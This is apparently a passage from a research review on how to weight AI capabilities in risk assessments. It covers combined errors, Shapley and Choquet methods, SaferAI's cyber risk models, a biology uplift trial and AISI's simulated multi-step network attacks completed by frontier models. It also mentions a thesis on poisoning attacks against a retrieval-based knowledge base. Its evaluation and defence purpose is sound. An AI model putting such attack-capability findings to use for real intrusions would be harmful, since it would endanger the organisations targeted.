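Multiplication also needs a justification. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a single zero makes the whole product zero, which is right only if that factor is necessary. A model without direct access to tools, for example, can still cause harm through people who act on its output. An evaluator who entered zero for access would conclude that the risk was zero and give every other capability a weight of zero.

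### Errors about several capabilities at once

A derivative gives the effect of an error about one capability when the other estimates are right, but usually several are wrong. Suppose an evaluator understates both B and C by 0.1. Separately, these errors would lower the overall estimate by 0.018 and 0.054, a total of 0.072. Together they lower it from 0.108 to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, a change of 0.063. Overstating both by 0.1 raises it by 0.081. Adding the separately weighted errors therefore gives too large an effect when both capabilities are underestimated and too small an effect when both are overestimated.

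An evaluator worried about misses still has a problem, because underestimating several necessary steps at once can hide most of the risk. If the evaluator understates each of the three steps by 25%, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, of the true risk. With ten necessary steps, it would be less than 6%.

Independent noise does less damage because estimates that are too high partly offset those that are too low. On a logarithmic scale, where the errors in a product add up, three independent errors of the same typical size combine to about 1.7 (the square root of three) times the size of one, while three identical errors combine to three times the size. For ten steps, the figures are 3.2 and 10. If independent estimates are each right on average, their product is too, but estimates that are all too low make the product much too low.

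Under-elicitation is often a shared error, because the same weak scaffolding or refusals can lower a model's scores on the tests for all three steps. Wisakanto and colleagues expect under-elicitation to be the norm in red teaming, since testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. If the estimates for B and C in the example were 25% too low, the true figures would be 0.8 and 0.27. With A at its maximum of 1, the pathway would then succeed 21% of the time, about twice the reported figure.

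One advantage of a shared cause is that evidence about one step is also evidence about the others. If better elicitation raised the estimate for B by a third, evaluators would have good reason to repeat the tests of A and C with the same method.

Under-elicitation that affects every capability is most serious when a pathway has many necessary steps. Understating all three capabilities by 25% gives an estimate that is 88% of the true result if any one of them would be enough, and 75% under a strict bottleneck or an additive index.

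Success at the different steps can also be correlated. Suppose half of the actors have a 90% chance at B and a 35% chance at C, while the other half have 30% and 5%. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, but the pathway now succeeds with probability 0.149, 37.5% higher than the product of the averages, because people who get through B also tend to be good at C. Evaluators who test each step on a different group of participants would miss this because they measure only the averages. With no information about the correlation, they could say only that the probability is between 0 and 0.2. Having the same participants attempt several steps in a row would narrow the range.

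Correlation matters for defences too. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail at once 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure may have correlated failures.

### Dividing the uplift among capabilities

When capabilities depend on one another, it is also hard to say how much of the uplift each one caused. In the example, AI help raises the pathway's chance of success by 0.084. Giving an otherwise unaided actor help with just one step raises it by 0.003 for A, 0.048 for B or 0.008 for C. These increases add up to only 70% of the uplift because they leave out the joint effects. The reductions from removing help with one step at a time total 0.111, or 132% of the uplift, because they count the joint effects more than once.

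The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total without leaving anything out or counting it twice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a player's average contribution over every order in which the players could join a group. Here the players are AI help with A, B and C, which can join in six orders.

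| Order in which AI help arrives | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| A, C, B | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| B, A, C | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| B, C, A | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| C, A, B | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| C, B, A | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| Average | 0.0072 | 0.0597 | 0.0172 |
| Share of uplift | 8.5% | 71% | 20.4% |

As Kumar and colleagues explain, this is the only way to divide the whole total that meets three conditions: players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares are added too. Because of the third condition, an evaluator with several pathways can calculate the shares of expected harm in each pathway and then add them up.

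The same method can divide a combined error. When B and C are both 0.1 too low, the error about B accounts for 0.018 of the shortfall if it is introduced first and 0.009 if it is introduced second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.0135. C's is 0.0495, and the two add up to the full 0.063. An evaluator could use these figures afterwards to see which estimate contributed most to the shortfall. A regulator should not base penalties on them, because they depend on the outcomes and could bring back the incentive to misreport.

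Kumar and colleagues criticised the use of Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, where the players are the model's inputs. Two of their objections also apply to risk models. One is that the result depends on what the analyst counts as a separate player. Suppose an evaluator has two tests that measure exactly the same help with B, and enters both as players. Each gets 33%, so together they get 66% instead of 71%, and C's share rises to 24%, even though the threat hasn't changed.

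The other objection is that the calculation relies on combinations of inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. To measure what the first two contribute, the method has to run the model on combinations that break this rule. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) likewise argues that some combinations should not count when assigning importance.

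In the abstract pathway, a model might be able to help with C only if it already helps with B. Then only the three orders with B before C would make sense, and averaging over them gives C a weight of 31% and B 60%. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to restrict the orders in this way, but they see it as a significant limitation that the result depends so much on the analyst's prior knowledge. This matters less for a risk model, which should state its causal assumptions anyway.

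A third objection is weaker here. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give importance to inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to inputs that are relevant. That can't happen when the players are kinds of help that never reduce the risk. Help that makes no difference adds zero in every order, and help that makes a difference in some combination adds a positive amount in at least one order. But a capability that increased harm in some combinations and reduced it in others, as a skill useful for both attack and defence might, could get zero importance because its contributions could cancel out.

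Even a correct Shapley value describes past uplift, so evaluators should not use it to weight forecast errors.

### Weights for combinations

Evaluators can also report the joint effects separately instead of dividing them among the capabilities. In the example, 0.059 of the 0.084 uplift comes from help with single steps. Another 0.023 appears only when AI helps with two steps together, most of it from B and C, and the last 0.002 appears only when AI helps with all three.

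The interaction index for a pair of capabilities is the gain from having both minus the gains from having each alone, averaged over the possible combinations of the other capabilities. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) describes a scale from −1, where one capability makes the other redundant, to 1, where they are fully complementary. As a share of the total uplift, the index is 0.20 for B and C, 0.08 for A and B, and 0.02 for A and C. All three are positive because each step is worth more when the others are likely to succeed. The index would be negative for two capabilities that provided alternative routes.

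These interactions are modest because the actor in the example already has some ability at every step. A novice might have only a 1% chance of success at each step without AI help, but the same 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with it. The uplift would be about 0.108, and 92% of it would appear only when AI helped with all three steps. Help with one step would leave the overall chance of success below 0.01%, and help with two would raise it to about 0.5% at most. An evaluator who tested one kind of help at a time would probably report no meaningful uplift.

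Whether capabilities interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Steps that multiply together do not interact on a logarithmic scale, because their effects add. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a score that uses an S-shaped curve to convert a sum of terms for single factors and pairs of factors into a value between 0 and 1. They note that a positive term for a pair does not guarantee a positive interaction in the final score, because the curve flattens near its limit. Their equation is uncalibrated, but the point applies generally. Evaluators asking about harm should measure interactions on the scale of expected harm.

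The Choquet integral builds interactions into a single score. In an ordinary weighted sum, each capability has a weight. In a Choquet integral, each set of capabilities has one, from 0 for the empty set to 1 for the full set. With the scores in the example, the integral is

0.2 × w(ABC) + (0.6 − 0.2) × w(AB) + (0.9 − 0.6) × w(A),

where w is the weight of a set. All three capabilities reach 0.2, A and B go on to 0.6, and A alone reaches 0.9. If each capability adds a third to the weight of any set, the score is the ordinary average, 0.57. If only the full set has any weight, the score is the strict bottleneck, 0.2.

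The evaluator can also choose something in between, a softer bottleneck in which the weakest capability counts most but the others still count. For example, if any single capability has a weight of 0.1 and any pair has a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.35. A small change in C, the weakest capability, then has a weight of 0.7, while a change in B has a weight of 0.2 and a change in A has a weight of 0.1. If C overtakes B, the two exchange weights.

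The drawback is that n criteria require 2ⁿ − 2 weights, which is 6 for three capabilities but 1,022 for ten. For this reason, *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) considers direct use of the method hardly feasible. Analysts often keep only the terms for single criteria and pairs, which reduces the number for ten capabilities to 55. *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017), which evaluates social housing projects, treats pairs as enough to represent a decision maker's preferences.

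Pairwise interactions may be enough for housing, but using only them would work poorly for the novice because they leave out the three-way effect that makes up 92% of the uplift. The weights in these applications also represent decision makers' preferences, whereas a risk evaluator needs weights that reflect how harm occurs. An evaluator with estimated probabilities and a risk model can calculate the result directly, so the Choquet integral is more useful for combining test scores that nobody can yet convert into probabilities.

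### Safe alone, unsafe together

If an actor has no chance of completing any step without help, the whole uplift depends on the combination of capabilities. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) formally proves that components can be safe separately and unsafe together. In this framework, a system either has a capability or lacks it, and rules state which sets of capabilities together produce a new one. A system is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

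The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. The rule is that the first two capabilities together produce the third, which is forbidden. An agent with only the first capability is safe, and so is an agent with only the second, but the two agents together can reach the third. This cannot happen if every rule has a single input, because two agents together could then reach only what one of them could already reach alone.

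Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew the underlying fact, but claims to be the first to prove it for combinations of AI capabilities. The proof is easy to check by hand. That matters because it is inconsistent with another theorem in the same preprint, which states that adding capabilities has diminishing returns. In the three-capability example, adding the first capability yields only that capability, while adding the second yields two, itself and the forbidden one.

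The theorem shows that unsafe combinations are possible, but not how common they are. To apply it, an evaluator would need to know all the rules, list every forbidden outcome, and decide whether each capability is present or absent. Spera leaves rules that work only some of the time to future research.

Spera also examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but not that they are dangerous. An automated rule identified many of these dependencies, and Spera had not yet completed a planned replication on two other datasets.

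Testing capabilities one at a time or in pairs can miss a danger. In the framework, a minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that reaches a forbidden outcome but would become safe if any one of them were removed. If the only such set has three members, every single capability and every pair will pass. The abstract pathway is an example if the developer has promised to add safeguards once the probability reaches 0.1. AI help with one step raises the probability to at most 0.072, and help with two steps to at most 0.096, but help with all three raises it to 0.108.

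Capabilities that are acceptable in pairs can exceed a risk threshold together, even when they do not interact. For example, if three capabilities each add 0.04 to the risk and the threshold is 0.1, any two are acceptable (0.08) but all three are not (0.12). So an evaluator can't assume a combination is safe just because the measured interactions are small.

In Spera's framework, removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe, so a test showing that a full combination is safe also covers every smaller one. This would save many tests, since ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. But it would not hold if one of the capabilities acted as a safeguard, such as the ability to recognise and refuse a dangerous request. A failed test of the full combination would also not show which capabilities were responsible.

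Other researchers reach similar conclusions. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) use the theory of computation to argue that agents proven safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) relates the problem to one that programmers have long dealt with, in which software features work separately but conflict when combined. Programmers use combinatorial interaction testing to look for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger.

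Raman and colleagues apply the same concern to risk thresholds. They argue against relying on tests of individual models, citing a 2024 study by Mangal and colleagues in which a group of open-source models outperformed single fine-tuned models on various tasks.

### Bottleneck analysis

Evaluators cannot test every combination, so they need a way to choose which to examine. The probabilistic risk assessment framework of Wisakanto and colleagues begins with bottleneck analysis. Assessors take one aspect of a system at a time, raise it to the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harms become possible. An aspect can be a capability, specialist knowledge, access to tools, or a vulnerability in society.

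For the abstract pathway, this resembles risk achievement worth, except that each probability is raised to a plausible maximum instead of to certainty. If the maxima are 0.95 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, raising each one alone takes the pathway's probability to 0.114, 0.144 and 0.162, so C matters most. If C could plausibly reach only 0.25, raising it would give 0.135, and B would matter more even though C's derivative is still three times B's.

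The method is also meant to reveal new pathways, which a derivative cannot do because it describes only the pathways already in the risk model. If a higher level of some capability opened another pathway, the evaluator would have to change the formula and recalculate all the weights.

Raising one aspect at a time can miss the effect of raising several together, just as testing one capability at a time can. Suppose A is at 0.9 but B and C are both at 0.01. Raising either B or C to 0.9 brings the pathway to only 0.008, while raising both brings it to 0.73. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add aspect interaction analysis, in which assessors examine pairs of aspects and ask whether the two together open a pathway that neither opens alone, amplify an existing risk, or change its nature.

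Assessors cannot go through every combination of three or more aspects because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system, which together could allow sophisticated attack planning, though no two of them would be enough. They recommend cataloguing known and imagined threats of this kind instead of listing every combination. This is practical, but it misses combinations that nobody has thought of.

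The example also shows why a weight can change even if the model stays the same. If a model has the reasoning and the knowledge but no privileged access, small errors in predicting either capability would hardly affect the estimate for that pathway. The same errors could matter a great deal if a customer later connects the model to a system with privileged access, so evaluators should also recalculate the weights when a model's access changes.

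## What have risk models and trials found about which capabilities drive harm?

Risk models and trials have not found one capability that drives harm across threats. In the most detailed published risk models, which cover hacking, the added harm comes from different factors in different scenarios. A laboratory trial and a simulated network attack each tested a long sequence of steps, and in both, progress through the steps poorly predicted completion of the whole sequence.

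### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The risk models come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In every scenario, the expected harm per year, in dollars, is the product of four factors:

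number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, as in the abstract pathway. The cyber study divides an attack into up to 14 kinds of step, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. It assumes that the attack fails if any of these steps fails, and it leaves out steps whose failure would not stop the attack. An attacker may have several methods for a step and needs only one to work.

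Experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the attacker has completed the previous step, so the steps do not have to be independent. In the earlier example of two groups of actors with different skills, an expert asked about C this way should answer 0.275 instead of 0.2, which would make the product correct.

To estimate the effect of AI help, Murray and colleagues relate each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or patch. They measure a model's ability by the hardest task it can complete. Experts then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had a model of that ability. The study compares a baseline without useful AI help with two levels of ability. The first represents the best results in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.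 The second represents a hypothetical model that can complete the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and revised them. For the full set of scenarios, the team used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the simulated experts' figures for implausible values.

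### Steps that nobody estimated

The ransomware scenario has ten factors, each with five benchmark tasks, so every expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. To limit the work, the team did not ask about any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more.

This rule gives AI help with those steps a weight of zero. That is easy to defend for a single step, because raising a necessary step's chance of success from 0.85 to 1 multiplies the pathway's chance of success by only about 1.18. In the nuclear engineers' terms, the rule ignores steps with a risk achievement worth below about 1.18. Their usual cut-off is 2, which would exclude more steps.

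However, several omitted steps can matter together. If a pathway has five necessary steps, each with a 0.85 chance of success, and AI help makes all of them certain, the pathway becomes 2.25 times as likely to succeed. The rule also relies on accurate baselines. If an expert puts a step at 0.85 when its true probability is 0.6, the rule omits a step whose chance of success AI help could multiply by as much as 1.67.

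A step that nearly always succeeds may still take most of an attacker's time. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that defines a bottleneck as any step that uses at least 10% of the resources for an attack. Under that definition, a step with a 95% chance of success could be the most important one to evaluate. SaferAI's models can account for resources saved on such a step only indirectly, by raising the number of attackers or attempts.

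### From estimates to total harm

The cyber study combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the program picks an expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It then records the spread of the results.

Each draw uses a single expert's estimates for all the factors. Suppose one of two experts thinks AI help doubles all four factors, while the other thinks it changes nothing. Multiplying each expert's factors gives 16 times the baseline for the first and 1 times the baseline for the second, an average of 8.5. Averaging the two experts on each factor first would give 1.5 per factor, and multiplying those averages gives only 5.1. Expected harm is therefore higher when the experts who give high estimates for one factor also give high estimates for the others.

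The width of each range also affects the simulation's results. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the limits and m is the most likely value. With limits of 1 and 15 and a most likely value of 2, the mean is 4. If an expert then raises the most likely value to 2.5 but narrows the limits to 1 and 4, the mean falls to 2.5.

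In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated harm was lower with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts thought that these models could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the means further. A reader who saw only the totals could easily mistake the drop caused by the ranges for a finding about AI capabilities.

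### Which factors drove the increase

In the other seven scenarios, the models of October 2025 increased the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues divided the changes in the logarithm of harm among the four factors using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur.

This makes the calculation much simpler. If AI help changes a factor from B to U, it multiplies harm by U/B, whatever the other factors are. On a logarithmic scale it adds ln(U/B) in every order, so the average is also ln(U/B). The study then divides each result by the sum of all the results, ignoring their signs. In this table, the changes are fictional:

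| Factor | Harm multiplied by | Logarithm | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Attempts per attacker | 0.8 | −0.22 | −14% |
| Chance of success | 1.5 | 0.41 | 26% |
| Harm per success | 1.25 | 0.22 | 14% |

Harm triples overall. The percentages add up to about 100% only if the minus sign is ignored, because they are shares of all the movement, up or down. A factor with a 45% share therefore did not necessarily cause 45% of the increase.

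Shares calculated on a logarithmic scale cannot show that two kinds of help are worth more together, because the effects of multiplied factors add on that scale. For the novice in the earlier example, 92% of the uplift appeared only when AI helped with all three steps. Shapley values on the ordinary scale are nearly equal for steps A, B and C, at 34%, 34% and 32%. On the logarithmic scale they are 39%, 35% and 26%, which reflect only how much each step improved.

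None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and the largest contributor in one could have a negligible or negative share in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to constraints such as limited infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police. When the study broke the chance of success into steps, five kinds of step had more influence than the rest, but again without a consistent pattern. Weights from one scenario would therefore be a poor guide to another, even within hacking.

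### Which factors drove the uncertainty

The cyber study measures each factor's contribution to uncertainty with Borgonovo's delta indices. These compare the probability distribution of total harm before and after someone learns the exact value of one factor. In the usual form, the index for factor i is

δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy],

where f(y) is the original distribution of harm and f(y | xᵢ) is the distribution once the factor's value is known. The integral is the area between the two curves, and E averages it over the values the factor might have. The index is 0 if learning the factor changes nothing, and it can never exceed 1.

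A delta index measures how much learning a factor changes the probability distribution of harm, but not how much the factor changes the amount of harm. Suppose harm is the product of two independent factors, one equally likely to be 1 or 100 and the other equally likely to be 1 or 2. Harm is then 1, 2, 100 or 200. Learning either factor rules out two of these values, so both have an index of 0.5, although the first can change harm a hundredfold and the second only twofold. Smoother distributions would overlap and give the second factor a lower index, but an evaluator who cares about the size of harm should still look at the variance.

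Murray and colleagues found that no single factor was enough to explain the spread in total harm, and concluded that all four contributed similarly. This gives evaluators no reason to concentrate on one of them. However, the result's reliability depends on the ranges used to produce it. The human experts' ranges widened steadily for more capable models, but the simulated experts' ranges did not.

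In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare simulated experts with human experts, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. Multiplying two such quantities that are each 70% lower is enough to produce this, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09.

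Most of that disagreement was therefore about how many people would attack, how often, and how much damage they would do. Hacking benchmarks don't measure these directly, so much of the uncertainty could remain even with better tests of a model's skills.

### What the cyber models leave out

The study advises readers not to base decisions on its exact figures. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, for example, so experts had to guess how well an AI model would manipulate people from how well it solved technical puzzles. The baseline figures are uncertain because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. The risk models also treat each step as a simple success or failure, assume attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, and leave out improvements in defence.

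Because the study uses only two benchmarks, it can hardly distinguish the many capabilities an attack might need. An error in one benchmark score, such as from under-elicitation, also affects every factor that depends on that score.

Each factor depends on only one benchmark, because two benchmarks with five levels each would require 25 estimates per factor instead of five. The study therefore cannot show whether two capabilities together help with a single step more than either does alone. It includes interactions between steps only because it assumes that the attacker needs all of them, which the models cannot test.

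### The gap between a benchmark and a step

SaferAI had piloted the method on a single step earlier in 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully, given the hardest Cybench task that its AI model could solve. Their estimates rose from a baseline of 25% to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

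Only seven experts answered for every task, and the team excluded two of them because they had misunderstood the question. The other five had worked in two groups. After discussing the fourth of the five tasks, the three experts in one group estimated 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both estimated 33%. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve such puzzles. The second thought isolated puzzles were too unlike the messy work of a real attack.

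Murray and colleagues call this distance between a test result and what it means in practice the inference gap. If the step is necessary, the difference between 60% and 33% changes the estimate for the whole pathway by a factor of 1.8. More puzzles of the same kind would measure the model's score more precisely but wouldn't settle which group was right. The pilot instead recommends uplift studies, in which people attempt something closer to the real task with and without AI help.

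### Novices in a laboratory

The 153-participant trial mentioned earlier is the largest such study in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

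Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with AI access making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

The group with AI access had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, including 69% against 55% in cell culture, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis planned after the results were in, and estimated that AI access multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

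They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI access had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An evaluator who weighted every step equally would conclude that AI helped fairly consistently, while one who counted only completion of the core sequence would find no benefit. Both summaries are accurate, but help with early steps does little for the final outcome if most people fail at a later one, although it could matter more to someone with more than eight weeks.

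The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group.

In the researchers' own model, the core sequence was 1.32 times as likely to succeed with AI help. It would be wrong to cube 1.4 and conclude that success was nearly three times as likely, because 1.4 is an uncertain average for a typical task and the people who succeed at one task may be the ones who succeed at the others. Participants also worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, and did not have to join them into one continuous project, so the trial did not test any difficulty that arises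 from connecting the steps.

The trial also can't show how different kinds of AI help interact, because everyone in the AI group could use the models for everything. To measure interactions, researchers would have to assign a separate group to each combination of tasks with AI help. Three tasks would require eight groups, or more than 2,500 people at 320 per group, and interactions are usually harder to detect than overall effects. Researchers could run a smaller study by choosing tasks that more people complete, but they would learn less about the difficult steps.

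### A network attack with 32 steps

Researchers can repeat an automated test much more easily than a human trial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

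The two models look fairly similar on average, and much of the gap between their averages came from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed, in which it got past whatever had stopped the others. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

A small improvement at every step can also greatly increase the chance of finishing. If every step had the same chance of success and a run ended at the first failure, completing an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% chance of success at each step and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 would imply 97.6% and 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview only three, as one would expect if a few steps were much harder than the rest, but ten runs are too few to establish this.

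The average score also depends on how the evaluator groups the steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to score the same attack by grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones. If each milestone counts equally, a step in a two-step milestone has three times the weight of a step in a six-step milestone. Neither this score nor a simple count of steps reflects how much each step contributes to finishing the attack.

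In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The increase from three to six could be due to chance. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also finished AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

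Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, shows how one weak step can hide a model's other abilities. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial part, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. The result therefore gave evaluators no sound basis for entering a low figure for that ability.

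Testing the whole sequence captures any interactions between the capabilities it requires, which separate tests miss. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of narrower hacking tests, but finished The Last Ones, a longer attack, only three times in ten. This may mean that it struggled to combine skills it already had, or that the longer attack needed skills the narrow tests did not cover. AISI could find out more by completing one step for the model and measuring how much more often it then finished, which would directly estimate that step's importance.

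The results also depend on the test conditions. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising as models used more computing power during an attempt, with no sign of levelling off. Other conditions made the attacks easier. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network. The tests therefore gave no weight to a model's ability to avoid detection, which might be the limiting factor in an attack on a well-defended company.

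### Newer risk models

The risk model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) uses completion of the whole attack as its main sign of danger. The paper rejects Cybench as an indicator because the best models now score about 93% on it. It proposes that developers strengthen safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. Partial progress would not trigger this requirement.

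Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. This does not work as intended, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A single completion in ten attempts, with a lower end of about 0.25%, would be enough. Requiring a lower end above 5% would guard against chance, and would take three completions in ten attempts.

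Their estimate of harm has much the same structure as SaferAI's. It multiplies the volume of attacks, the chance of success (which accounts for the necessary steps) and the harm per success, but also includes a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That figure assumes that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year. At $100 billion, the low end of the range they cite, the access limit would be about 7.5%.

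Anterola and colleagues describe these inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. They also take the step probabilities for one class of attacker from SaferAI's work, so agreement between the two models would not be independent evidence. Their results table for The Last Ones combines the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged in April with the six completions by the newer version, which could make the two measures seem more closely related than they are.

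Developers' own thresholds measure different factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several. The AI company Magic used a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack, Meta referred to flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find, and xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cheaper attacks may mainly increase the number of attempts, while finding harder flaws may mainly increase the chance of success. SaferAI found no factor that was consistently the most important, so a developer that watches only one could miss an increase in harm caused by another.

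For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold, and used their framework to identify the missing evidence.

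## Do severity weights change evaluation results in practice?

Severity weights change an evaluation's result when errors fall mainly on high-weight items or mainly on low-weight items. When errors are spread evenly across items, the weighted and unweighted error rates are nearly the same, however large the weights are. Yu and colleagues found in their review that few safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, which is why much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine and building regulation. The errors in those fields are usually a model's own mistakes rather than an evaluator's wrong predictions, but the arithmetic of weighting is the same.

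### How far weights can move an error rate

Let w be an item's weight, and let e be 1 if the model gets the item wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The weighted error rate then differs from the plain one by

cov(w, e) / mean(w),

where the covariance, cov(w, e), is positive if errors are more common on heavily weighted items. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a weight of 10, the others have a weight of 1, and a model gets ten questions wrong. If one of its errors is on a heavy question and nine are on light ones, both error rates are 10%. If all ten are on heavy questions, the weighted rate is 53%, and if all ten are on light ones, it is 5%.

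In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He weighted errors by severity on a benchmark of 150 questions about UK building rules. The weights were 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. Across 97 runs of one question-answering system, many of them under attack from planted documents, weighting raised the error rate by an average of only half a percentage point. The weighted rate was higher in 71 runs, lower in 17 and the same in 9, but the runs share the same questions, so they are not independent evidence of a consistent effect. In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the 95% interval for the difference between the weighted and unweighted rates included zero.

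The benchmark's design limited how much the weights could change the results. The weights add up to 386, an average of 2.57 per question, so at least 86 of the 150 questions must have the top weight. Even if every error had been about life safety, the weighted error rate would have been only about 17% above the plain rate. The actual shift was about 4%. More extreme weights would also have had a limited effect, because with at least 86 questions at the top weight, the weighted rate cannot exceed 1.74 times the plain rate.

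The thesis by He is therefore weak evidence about evaluations in which dangerous items are rare. If five of the 150 questions had a weight of 24 and the rest had a weight of 1, the weighted rate could be up to 13.6 times the plain rate. Before running a weighted evaluation, an evaluator can calculate this maximum to see whether the weights could matter.

### A medical benchmark with weights of 1, 8 and 24

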